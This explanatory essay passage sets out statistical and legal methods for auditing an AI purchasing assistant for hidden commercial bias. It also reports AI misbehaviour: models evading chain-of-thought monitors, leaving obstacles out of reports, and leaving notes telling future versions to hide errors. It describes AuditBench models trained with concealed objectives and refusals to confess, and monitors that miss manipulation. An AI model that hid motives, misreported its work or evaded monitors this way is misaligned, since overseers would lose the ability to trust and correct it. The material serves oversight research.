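Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, applied a paired test to commissions in a simulated travel market. One language model played a booking agent told to maximise the platform's commission. It recommended packages of flights and hotels and wrote a short message about each. A second model played the traveller and considered every package twice, once with the agent's message and once with a plain template that gave the price, the commission rate and the extras. A fixed formula turned the traveller's impressions into a yes or a no. Liu used 143 pairs, all borderline cases where a message might change the answer.

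The traveller accepted 12 packages only with the agent's message and one only with the template, a net difference of 11 in 143, or 7.69 percentage points. With only 13 changed decisions, McNemar's test is easy to do by hand. Thirteen coin tosses have 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely outcomes, and only 28 of them split at least as unevenly as 12 to 1 in either direction, a probability of 0.3%.

When a different model played the traveller, all five flips favoured the agent. Five fair coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so no result with five flips can pass a 5% significance test. A later run with 270 pairs produced eight flips, all in the agent's favour, and did pass.

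No real traveller took part in the study, and it provides little evidence about a hidden preference among options. Both versions of each pair recommended the same package, so the test measured the effect of the message, not whether commissions influenced the agent's choice of package. The versions also differed in more than the commission, since one was written to persuade and the other was a template. An agent told to serve the traveller might have beaten the template too, but Liu did not include that comparison in the paired test. More than half of the agent's messages were refusals or hedges, and Liu reports that matching the pairs more strictly changes the size of the effect.

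The hospital's auditor could run a cleaner test by keeping the bids the same and changing which supplier pays the commission. The fifth supplier would pay it in one run and the second supplier in the other, and she would count how often the assistant's choice switched with the commission. If the payments appear only in the vendor's instructions to the assistant, she would need the vendor's help to run the test.

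### Why judging one output at a time fails

It would be simpler to have a second AI system read each recommendation and flag the suspicious ones. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested this approach in *Unknown Unknowns*. They set up small language models to behave normally except on chosen topics, where the models tried to influence the user in one of ten ways. For commercial manipulation, a model promoted Mercedes whenever someone asked about cars. AI judges then read the answers one by one. Half the answers contained the influence, and it was fairly obvious.

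| Judge | Missed, when told what to look for | False alarms, when told | Missed, when not told | False alarms, when not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

Commercial manipulation was harder to spot than most of the other kinds. Even when told to look for it, GPT-4.1 missed 32% of cases and o3 missed 64%. A newer model, GPT-5.4, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 when not told what to look for, but it missed more cases.

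Error rates like these become much worse in practice, because most real outputs are probably innocent. Let π be the share of outputs that are biased, *d* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of innocent outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are correct = *d*π ÷ [*d*π + *f*(1 − π)]

Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is biased, and the judge catches 90% of the biased ones with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 recommendations, the judge would flag 90 of the 100 biased ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 unbiased ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. If the bias changed 3.7% of decisions, as in the religion example, about 41% of the alarms would be correct. That is more manageable, but an auditor would still spend most of her time on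 unbiased recommendations.

The calculation also overstates how useful the judge is, because it assumes that biased recommendations look different from honest ones. The assistant might recommend the fifth bid in exactly the same words whether it prefers quick repairs or the supplier. The judge would then flag biased and honest recommendations at the same rate, so its flags would not help tell them apart. A paired test doesn't require anyone to decide whether a single recommendation is biased. It compares how often recommendations flip in each direction, which can reveal a preference over a thousand decisions even if it is too slight to see in any one of them.

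### What a clean result leaves open

A paired test covers only the factors that someone thought to vary. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant that asks the customer a question before a model picks a product. The model picked the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases after a neutral question, and in 70% after a question slanted towards one side of the choice. The slanted question left the customer with a worse product in 12 cases and a better one in none, and every choice stayed within the budget. An auditor who changed only names and prices would have missed this influence, because it came from the assistant's question. The purchasing assistant could do something similar by asking each ward how quickly it needs repairs and never asking about warranties.

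Automating the search for factors helps, but it isn't reliable. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran their method five times on the same model and task, it found a gender bias every time and a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice. Failing to find a bias in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

A preference that acts only under certain conditions can also escape detection. Suppose the assistant favours one supplier only when the pumps connect to the hospital's network, which happens in one tender out of 50. Even if the preference decides all of those tenders, its average effect is at most two percentage points, which is too small for 1,600 pairs to reveal reliably. But if the auditor guessed the condition and tested only tenders for networked pumps, six flips, all in the same direction, would be statistically significant at the 5% level. With a limited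 number of pairs, it is often better to test a few situations where a hidden preference would be especially valuable to someone than a random sample of everything the hospital buys. More pairs will hardly help if the condition is something the auditor would never guess, such as a phrase hidden in one supplier's documents. Researchers who plant such behaviours in models to test auditors rely on the conditions being hard to guess.

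A factor can also change the choice for a legitimate reason. An assistant may favour a supplier's bid under its real name because it knows the company has a good safety record. Arcuschin and colleagues treat their findings as candidates for further investigation, not as proof of discrimination. A follow-up test can sometimes narrow down the explanation. QwQ-32B had favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. The researchers added fluent Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to CVs and tested them on four other models. In the first 200 pairs, Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. That suggests the models were reacting partly to ethnicity and not just to a useful skill. However, none of these differences remained statistically significant after the full correction for multiple tests.

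The hospital could investigate a supplier's name in the same way. It could add the company's actual safety record to both versions of the bid, one with the real name and one with the invented name, and repeat the test. If the advantage disappears, the record probably explains it, and the hospital may decide to add safety records to its written standard. If the advantage remains, the assistant is responding to something else about the name, and the vendor should have to explain what it is.

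## Testing a single choice against the options that were rejected

A hospital might replace its patient-records system once in fifteen years, so it has too few of these purchases to show a pattern. By the time a losing bidder complains, the assistant's vendor may have retired the version that made the recommendation, which rules out a paired test. But the hospital still has the bids the assistant rejected. Its overseer can check whether the assistant's stated reason applies equally well to them, and compare how far each bid would have served the aim she suspects. American lawyers make the first kind of comparison in disputes about jury selection, and mathematicians make the second in disputes about election maps.

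### Struck jurors and seated jurors

In an American criminal trial, each side can usually remove a fixed number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. These peremptory strikes give a lawyer at least as much discretion as the hospital's standard gives its assistant. Prosecutors long used them to keep Black people off juries. Under a 1965 decision, a defendant who objected had to show that prosecutors had done this in case after case, which almost no defendant could do.

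The U.S. Supreme Court's *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) removed that requirement, so a defendant can now rely on the strikes in his own trial alone. If they suggest discrimination, the prosecutor has to give a reason other than race and can't simply say he acted in good faith. The judge then decides whether the stated reason was the real one. In May 2026 the Court added, by five votes to four, that the defence must always get a chance to argue that the stated reason was not the real one.

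One way to test a prosecutor's reason for striking a jury candidate is to see whether it also applies to the people the prosecutor kept. In *Miller-El v. Dretke*, a 2005 case from Texas, prosecutors had struck 10 of the 11 eligible Black candidates. The Supreme Court thought this was unlikely to be chance but found side-by-side comparisons of candidates more powerful. If the reason for striking a Black candidate applies just as well to a similar candidate of another race who served, that is evidence of discrimination. Lipton's point about explanation applies here, because a feature that two candidates share can't explain why one was struck and the other served. The judges had other evidence too. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *U.S. Supreme Court: Miller-El v. Dretke*, the prosecutors were guided by a jury-selection manual that emphasised race.

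*Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) shows how much can depend on the comparison. Curtis Flowers, who is Black, was tried six times for the murder of four people in a furniture store in a town of about 5,000. The same lead prosecutor handled every trial and struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors he could have struck (there are no figures for the fifth trial). At the sixth trial he struck Carolyn Wright, citing among other reasons that she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father. He accepted three white prospective jurors, Pamela Chesteen, Bobby Lester and Harold Waller.

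| Candidate | People in the case they knew | Defence witnesses they knew | Tie to Flowers's family | Tie to the victims' side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright (struck) | 34 | 19 | Had worked at the same store as his father | The furniture store had sued her over a debt |
| Chesteen | 31 | 14 | Served some of them at a bank | Friend of the store owner's daughter |
| Lester | 27 | About 6 | Met some of them at the same bank | Related by marriage to the store owner |
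| Waller | 18 | About 6 | None cited | Served on a school board with a victim |

The majority thought that the prosecutor's reasons for striking Wright also applied to the three white candidates. If connections had worried him, he would presumably have asked the three individually about theirs, but he did not. He also falsely claimed that Wright had once worked with Flowers's sister. Seven justices concluded that race was a substantial motive for the strike.

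In dissent, Justice Thomas stressed the differences. Wright knew more defence witnesses than any of the others, and he thought working alongside someone's father was a closer tie than serving a family at a bank. One of the people who had sued her over the debt was the owner's daughter, who testified at the trial. The majority considered the debt unimportant because it was 13 years old and Wright had paid it. Thomas added that the white candidates had friends or relatives on the victims' side, so any prosecutor would want to keep them and would avoid questions that might give the defence grounds to remove them.

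The justices disagreed about how similar two prospective jurors must be for the comparison to count. The Court doesn't require an exact match, because a prosecutor could always point to some difference. But a looser standard makes it easier to mistake an honest strike for a pretext. The majority conceded that striking Wright might have been permissible in a different context, and it relied on the comparison only together with the history of the earlier trials, the strikes at the sixth trial and the prosecutor's questioning. Justice Alito voted with the majority but said he would have upheld the conviction in a case without this unusual history.

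### What a lawyer can still hide

The prosecutor asked the five Black candidates he struck 145 questions in total and the 11 seated white jurors 12. The Court explained that uneven questioning can defeat a comparison, because a lawyer who questions one group at length will probably find something to object to in each member. If he asks the other group almost nothing, no one can tell from the record whether its members have the same faults. Every candidate he strikes then has a documented flaw that no seated juror appears to share.

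The imbalance in this case was large enough to count as evidence itself, although the Court accepts that uneven questioning can have innocent causes. Thomas complained that the prosecutor couldn't win, since the majority faulted him for asking Wright too few questions and would have called it unequal treatment if he had asked more. A prosecutor can also accept one Black juror to disguise the pattern, and the majority suspected that this prosecutor had done so. A prosecutor who asked everyone the same questions and gave only true reasons would be much harder to catch.

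### Applying the reason to the losing bids

The purchasing officer can make the same comparison with her eight pump bids in a few minutes. The assistant said it chose the fifth bid because the supplier repairs faults within two days, so she looks up the repair times in the other seven. If three of them also promise two days, repair time may explain why the assistant rejected the four slower suppliers, but not why it chose the fifth bid over the other three fast ones. The officer should then ask what separates the fifth bid from those three, and check that reason against them too.

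This will catch a careless assistant, but a biased one can pick its favourite first and then search for a reason that fits only that bid. Suppose the bids differ in *k* features that a buyer could reasonably care about, and each bid is equally likely to be the best on each feature. The chance that the favourite is the best on at least one of them is

1 − (7/8)^k

This comes to 41% with four features, 74% with ten and 93% with twenty. If the assistant can combine features, as in "the fastest repairs of any pump with a three-year warranty", it will almost always find a reason for its choice. Few people in a small town would match Wright on every point that Thomas listed, but few would match anyone else on that many points either.

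The officer can make it harder to find a reason after the fact by having the assistant name the features that matter before it sees the bids. She can also require it to ask every supplier the same questions, and keep a count of how many it asks each one. If it asks the second supplier about twenty past faults and the fifth about none, the bids will look different on paper even if the pumps are equally reliable.

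A failed comparison is weaker evidence of a hidden motive in a language model than in a prosecutor. A prosecutor presumably knows why he struck someone, so a false reason suggests that he is hiding a worse one. A language model may write its reasons after its choice and get them wrong without hiding anything. Factual mistakes are also weaker evidence. The Court treated a series of false statements about Black candidates as a clue to the prosecutor's motive, but language models make mistakes on many subjects, so the officer would have to check whether the errors mostly help one supplier. Still, if the stated reason fits the losing bids equally well, it doesn't explain the choice, and she can fairly send the recommendation back.

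### How extreme is an election map?

An overseer can also ignore the stated reasons and look only at how the choice serves the suspected aim. The best-developed method comes from the study of election maps. In the United States, each congressional district elects one representative, and whoever draws the boundaries can weaken a party by packing its voters into a few districts. In Pennsylvania in 2012, Democratic candidates won 50.20% of the vote but only 5 of the 18 seats. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016), in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, caution that such a gap does not prove the map was rigged. Democrats often live close together in cities, so they might lose seats even if the person drawing the map had no interest in the result.

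Analysts therefore compare the enacted map with a reference set of other lawful maps. *Seed-Fill-Shift-Repair* describes several of these sets. For North Carolina, Mattingly and Vaughn changed a map at random and saved a copy only after 100,000 steps, so that the saved maps would be independent. Tam Cho and Liu generated more than a billion maps and kept 250,000. If such a set is a fair random sample, a map drawn without regard to party would be more extreme than 99.9% of the others about one time in 1,000.

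It is hard to know whether the sample of district maps is representative. There are far too many lawful maps to list, so analysts often reach new ones by a random walk that changes one small area at a time. Nobody knows how many steps the walk needs before its starting point stops affecting which maps it reaches. After more than a trillion steps from Pennsylvania's map, several districts were still roughly where they had started.

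Chikina and colleagues proved that a shorter walk can still give a valid test:

1. Define a lawful map. Theirs had 18 districts of nearly equal population, each in one piece, without holes and reasonably compact.
2. Choose a score. They used two, the variance of the Democratic vote share across districts and the gap between its median and its mean.
3. Start from the enacted map. At each step, pick a precinct on the edge of a district at random and move it to the neighbouring district if the result is lawful.
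4. Let ε be the fraction of maps on the walk, including the enacted one, that score at least as extremely as the enacted one.
5. The result is significant at √(2ε).

If ε is one in a million, √(2ε) is about 0.0014, so if someone had drawn the enacted map at random from all the lawful ones, the chance of a result this extreme would have been at most 0.14%.

The square root comes from a short proof that assumes the walk is reversible, meaning that it has the same statistical behaviour run backwards as forwards. The simplest case is a map more extreme than every other map on a walk of *k* steps.

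- Let *p* be the chance that a randomly drawn map is the most extreme on a *k*-step walk that starts from it.
- Now take a map from somewhere along such a walk. Because the walk is reversible, the steps before it and after it are like two separate walks that start from it, neither of them longer than *k*. The chance that it beats every map on both sides is therefore at least *p*².
- The walk contains *k* + 1 maps, and only one of them can be the most extreme, so (*k* + 1)*p*² ≤ 1.
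- Therefore *p* ≤ 1/√(*k* + 1), which is √ε because ε is 1/(*k* + 1) in this case.

Allowing for other maps that are as extreme as the enacted one raises the limit to √(2ε).

The square root makes the test demanding. A map more extreme than 99% of those on its walk is significant only at √0.02, or about 0.14, which is very weak evidence. But a computer can take enough steps to make much stronger evidence possible. Chikina and colleagues tried four definitions of a compact map with both scores, and all eight results were significant at levels below 0.0004. In one run, the enacted map had a higher variance than any of more than a trillion others.

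A test that Besag and Clifford described in 1989 gives a stronger result from the same number of steps. It splits the *k* steps at random between two walks from the enacted map. A randomly drawn map would then be equally likely to fall anywhere along the combined walk, so it would have only a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the most extreme millionth. Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019), in *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests*, find this version harder to explain in public policy. They prove that two walks of *k* steps each from the enacted map give a significance of 2ε, which is almost as good, without random lengths.

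They also separate how unusual a map is from how sure the analyst can be that it is unusual. For example, an analyst might run four separate walks from the enacted map and find that it ranks in the most extreme millionth of maps on each one. If the map were not among the 0.1% of lawful maps most prone to that result, the chance of getting it would be at most (2 × 0.000001 ÷ 0.001)², or four in a million. The analyst can then tell a court that the map is more unusual than 99.9% of lawful maps and state the risk of being wrong separately.

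One of the four used these methods successfully in gerrymandering cases in Pennsylvania and North Carolina. In 2018 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down the state's congressional map under the state constitution. In June 2019, on the same day it decided the census case, the U.S. Supreme Court closed the federal courts to claims of partisan gerrymandering in *Rucho v. Common Cause*. It held that federal judges have no workable legal standard for deciding when a map is too partisan, though state courts may still apply their own constitutions. That left open how much advantage a legislature may give its own party. A map's rank among a trillion maps doesn't settle this, because it measures only how unusual the map is. The hospital is better placed than the courts because it can set its own limit in advance.

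### Ranking the assistant's choice

Ranking the bids in the pump tender can prove very little. If the fifth bid earns the parts company the most, an impartial assistant would still have picked it one time in eight, so even the strongest possible result would happen by chance 12.5% of the time. The officer would need 20 acceptable options to reduce that to 5%, and 100 to reduce it to 1%.

Larger decisions offer more possible choices to compare. Suppose the hospital is equipping a new wing and asks the assistant for a single plan covering five kinds of equipment, with eight acceptable bids for each. There are 8⁵, or 32,768, possible plans. The officer obtains 99 comparable plans from a source without the suspected motive, adds the assistant's plan, and ranks all 100 by how much each would earn the parts company. If the assistant has no preference, its plan is equally likely to take any place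 in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. More generally, if *r* of the alternatives earn the company at least as much as the assistant's plan, the probability of a result at least this extreme is (*r* + 1)/100.

This doesn't mean that the assistant is 99% likely to be biased. If hidden motives are rare, many alarms will be false, as with the AI judges. The officer should also look at the dollar amounts, because a plan can rank first by only fifty dollars.

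She doesn't need a random walk if she can easily find other acceptable plans. A walk might help if the items had to work together and few combinations did. She could start from the assistant's plan and repeatedly swap one item, chosen at random, for another acceptable bid. To reach 1%, she would need a walk of about 20,000 plans, since √(2/20,000) is 0.01. The proof requires reversible steps, so asking a language model to keep revising the plan might not work, because the model may readily turn one plan into another but rarely turn it back.

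### When the ranking misleads

An honest assistant looks for quality, which may happen to go with the suspected aim. If a bid's quality and its profit for the parts company have a correlation of 0.5, an assistant that chose the best item of each kind would rank first for that profit against 99 randomly assembled plans roughly one time in five, not one time in 100. The officer therefore needs alternatives that were also chosen for quality. Experienced buyers could write them, but 99 plans would cost a lot. Another company's model would be cheaper but may share the leaning, since Wang and colleagues found similar preferences in the 20 models they tested. She could also give the same assistant, if it is still available, the bids with the suppliers' names and parts removed. It could still judge quality but would lack the information it needs to favour the parts company, unless it can recognise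 the suppliers in some other way.

She would learn almost nothing about a constant bias by running the same assistant unchanged 99 more times. If the assistant always favours the parts company, all 100 plans will favour that company, and the original will favour it most about one time in 100, the same rate as for an honest assistant. Repeated runs can reveal only what was peculiar to the original run, such as an instruction somebody added for that purchase alone. The random walk over election maps avoids this problem because the computer moves precincts without regard to how their residents vote.

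If the officer suspects more than one aim, she has to correct for their number, as she would for the factors in a paired test. For 20 aims the threshold is again 0.25%, and she needs at least 399 alternatives to reach it. With 99 alternatives, she can test at most five aims.

The officer cannot easily make an honest count of the aims if she thinks of one only after seeing the plan. She might notice that all five items run on the same company's software, score the plans by how much of it they use, and find that the assistant's plan comes first. But she chose that score because the plan stood out on it. Chikina and colleagues faced the same difficulty, since everyone had seen Pennsylvania's map before they tested it. They used two simple, familiar scores, one dating back to the nineteenth century, so that nobody could suspect them of trying many others first. The officer could list the interests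 worth scoring before the plan arrives. If she becomes suspicious later, she could ask a colleague who has not seen the plan to write the list.

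## Looking inside the selection process

The tests so far use only the assistant's inputs and outputs, so the officer has to guess what might be influencing it before she can test for it. Inside access would reduce the guesswork. She could ask to see five main things, which differ a good deal in what they can show.

| What the overseer sees | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
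| Operator instructions and payments | An order to favour a supplier, or a commission | A leaning from training |
| The candidates considered and their scores | A bid dropped early, or a score that nothing in the bid supports | Why the score is high |
| Written reasoning | A consideration that appears in the model's working | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Training data and rewards | Raters or scoring rules that favoured some suppliers | Whether the model learned to do the same |
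| Internal activations | An influence that appears nowhere in the text | Anything that current tools can't interpret |

### Instructions and payments

Anyone allowed to read an AI's instructions can easily find one to favour a sponsor. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, the system prompt contained a request to favour three airlines, which an overseer with access would have found within a minute. Without access, she would have had to suspect those airlines and then run enough paired bookings to confirm her suspicion.

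The officer should ask for the full text the model received for her tender. The vendor's software may assemble it from standing instructions, the hospital's rules and documents in a database, so the standing instructions alone could look innocent. She can't judge a line telling the assistant to prefer "approved partners" until she has seen the list of partners and knows whether they paid to be on it. Even without such an instruction, a vendor that earns a commission from the fifth supplier has little reason to look for a bias in that supplier's favour, or to remove one it finds.

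Even when nothing in the prompt favors an option, a model may have learned to favor it in training. Zhang and colleagues used prompts that named no sponsor, and DeepSeek-V2.5 still chose Google for nearly all its speech-recognition programs.

### Candidates and scores

The log may show which suppliers the assistant looked up, which bids it opened and how it scored them. If the assistant found a ninth bid and dropped it before the comparison, the officer would probably learn of this only from the log.

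Scores also contain more information than a list of winners, because a preference raises the favoured bid's score even in tenders that it loses. Take the supplier whose share of wins a hidden preference lifted from 12.5% to 16%. An auditor who only counted wins needed about 590 tenders to notice. If the scores follow a bell curve, a preference of that strength adds about 0.18 standard deviations to the supplier's score. The auditor can subtract the average score of the other seven bids from the favoured bid's score in each tender. That difference varies √(1 + 1/7), or 1.07, times as much as a single score. With the same error rates as before, she needs

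n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 1.07 ÷ 0.18]² ≈ 220 tenders

This is still more than five years of purchases for one hospital, and a supplier with better pumps would still deserve higher scores. But the auditor can also see where the extra points come from. If the fifth supplier always gains them under "reliability", and nothing in its bids supports that, she can ask the vendor to explain those reliability scores.

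All this assumes that the scores decide the choice. In conventional software, a formula calculates the scores and picks the highest, and the officer can rerun it. A language model may write a table of scores after it has made its choice, in which case the table is only another justification.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models sometimes write things that reveal misconduct. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. If a purchasing assistant's chain of thought mentioned the parts company's profit, the officer would have little need for a statistical test.

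A model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence when it mentions nothing suspicious. Arcuschin and colleagues found biases that models rarely mentioned in their reasoning. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) shows that written reasoning can justify a decision that something else determined.

The evidence may also be getting weaker as models improve. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the two models, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He concludes that such monitoring has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will. His conclusion goes further than the reported test results, and he accepts that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts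 at sabotage.

The same card reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Such omissions may matter more to a purchasing officer than evasion does. For example, an assistant might fail to open the second supplier's warranty document and not mention it. Its account of the fifth bid could be sound even though its comparison was unfair.

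### Training data and rewards

If a paired test shows that a supplier's name changes the AI's choice, and nothing in the instructions explains it, the cause is probably in the training. The people who rated the AI's practice recommendations may have preferred well-known brands. An auditor with the training records could check this by collecting pairs of recommendations that differed in little except the brand and counting how often the raters chose the better-known one. If the developer trained a second model to imitate the raters and produce rewards, the auditor could also run a paired test on it by changing the supplier's name and comparing the rewards.

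A biased reward gives the assistant an incentive, but the assistant may not have learned to follow it. To find out, the auditor could run the paired test on checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved during training. If the leaning stayed once it had appeared, she could start with the middle checkpoint and halve the remaining range after each test. With 64 checkpoints, six tests would be enough to find where the leaning appeared. She could then read the data and rewards from just before that point.

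Some evidence suggests that models pick up the preferences of whatever grades them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as that training went on. If the grader favoured large suppliers, a purchasing assistant might favour them too, even when the hospital had told it not to.

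### The informed oversight problem

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the informed oversight problem, which is that an overseer who knows less about an output than the agent does can't reward it correctly. This problem can keep even careful raters from training a hidden motive away with low rewards.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* restates Christiano's example of an agent that has to write an original critical analysis using the books in a large library. The overseer doesn't want plagiarism, but she can look at only a small fraction of the books. If the agent copies from a book she hasn't opened, the analysis looks original and she gives it a high reward, so training strengthens the copying.

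Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. The overseer, B, cares about the true value U(y) of an output y, but can only give a reward B(y). The agent, A, learns to maximise B(y). This produces good work if B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make with everything it knows. But A "may think thoughts B does not in the course of selecting y", so the estimate can fall short even if B is more intelligent than A. The purchasing officer is in B's position. She wants, among other things, a choice that wasn't influenced by anyone's profit, and she can't see whether it was.

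*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a related effect when AI agents do safety research. Optimisation would concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

#### Why a better justification doesn't solve it

Arbital compares two tasks. In one, an agent fills in part of a sudoku, and the overseer can't tell whether the entries fit any full solution. In the other, the agent supplies a picture of a cat, and the overseer can't tell whether it contains a hidden message. A comment under the article points out that these problems differ, because the sudoku agent can prove its entries are good by showing the full solution. Extracting a message from the picture would prove it was there, but there is no short proof that the picture contains none. A hidden motive is like the hidden message. An honest assistant could not write a document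 proving that nothing undisclosed had influenced it, however much justification the officer demanded.

Another proposal is for the overseer to reject any action she doesn't understand. The usual reply is that she would lose much of what makes the agent useful, because many good actions work for reasons that are hard to discover or explain. The assistant might have learned from thousands of repair records that a certain pump fails early in humid wards, but be unable to say why. An officer who ignored every such warning would buy pumps that break. It is also unclear what counts as understanding a purchase, since every purchase has some consequences that nobody foresees.

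The rule has a more basic weakness for choices among acceptable bids. The officer understands why a pump with two-day repairs is a good buy, so the fifth bid would pass her rule whatever hidden motive was behind it.

#### Penalties for rare discoveries

Saunders proposes a large penalty for misconduct that the overseer seldom detects. Suppose a good-looking analysis earns a reward of 1, and the overseer opens 10 of the library's 10,000 books at random. If the agent copied from one book, she has a 0.1% chance of finding it. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected reward for copying is

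0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001

so the agent does better to write something original. For other kinds of misconduct, Saunders suggests that the overseer could inspect randomly chosen parts of the agent's memory. That is a form of inside access, though she would need to see only a little of it each time.

The scheme needs a check that catches the misconduct at least occasionally, and someone has to know roughly how often it does. The scheme can also distort honest work. Saunders notes that an agent trying to avoid accidental resemblance to existing writing might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because so many more books discuss Shakespeare. A purchasing assistant under the same threat might avoid the best supplier because choosing it would look most like paid favouritism.

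The agent could also be rewarded for revealing what the overseer doesn't know. Christiano considered adding a reward for informative explanations to the reward for good outputs. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders explains that the two rewards can conflict, because the agent may do better to withhold an honest explanation that would make its output look worse.

Saunders proposes rating the output before the overseer reads the explanation, and rewarding only explanations from which she learns something new. An assistant that revealed for the first time how it steered money to the parts company would be rewarded for both the purchase and the disclosure. After that, the officer would know what to look for, and the same trick would earn no reward. He admits that a model might be able to steer purchases long before it could explain how, and that some tricks might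 have no explanation general enough to help the officer recognise the next one.

### Finding planted behaviours

Arbital also considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes, but this requires her to know something about how the agent works inside. In a language model, the nearest equivalent is its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Auditors can use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features that people can often label, such as "criticism of governments". They can also use an activation oracle, a second model trained to describe activations in words. In steering, they add a pattern to the activations to push the model towards, for example, more honest answers.

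Researchers test such tools by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with a model that they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They also mention a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which outside access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Human auditors can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator:

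1. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was a subtle bias towards promoting itself.
2. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with invented documents that described it.
3. They trained the models not to confess, either by showing them evasive answers or by also penalising confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession, this made 56 models.
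4. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any of the ten was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

The training in the third step made the models much less likely to confess, but all of them still showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model. Attempts to train an assistant to reason honestly could fail in a similar way. If the hospital's vendor penalised every mention of the parts company in the assistant's reasoning, the mentions might disappear while the preference remained.

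| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer that the investigator began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

All the tools in the table except steering are outside tools. The most successful one gave the model a fragment of text outside the usual chat format and let the model continue it. This may reveal things the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. The helper model wrote many varied fragments. Without a helper, the investigator didn't use the text-continuation tool at all in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

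Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and from evasive answers, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models whose training had penalised confessions. Steering towards honesty was harmful overall, partly because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

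Two of the behaviours resemble the hospital's problem. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. On one version of the model, the investigator found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two outside tools. Another set gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that used activations helped find this. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another. A purchasing assistant that favoured one supplier's documents might similarly reveal this by naming that supplier when asked to write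 a sample bid.

### Do auditors need the internals?

*AuditBench* suggests that an auditor may not need to read a model's activations to find a hidden preference. The best outside tools did better than the tools that used activations, even on the models where the activation tools helped. A hospital with a limited budget should therefore start with outside tests. It may still need the vendor's cooperation, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let users give the model raw text to continue or write the first words of its answer.

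But the table of goals lists access to a model's internals as necessary for the harder task of ruling out considerations that nobody thought to vary. Outside tools can't do that either. The best of them missed the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts. On models trained with demonstrations and with penalties for confessing, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

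Suppose one assistant in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor never accuses an innocent one. If an audit with a 58% success rate finds nothing, the chance that the assistant has a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to about 4.5%. With a 22.2% success rate, the chance falls only to 8%. The real figures could be worse, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew there was one to find. The experiment therefore can't show how often the investigator would accuse an innocent model.

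Activations may still be useful to auditors, because the investigator often had good evidence and failed to use it. For example, one model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable investigator might have done better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training leaves unusually clear traces in a model, so a leaning that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find.

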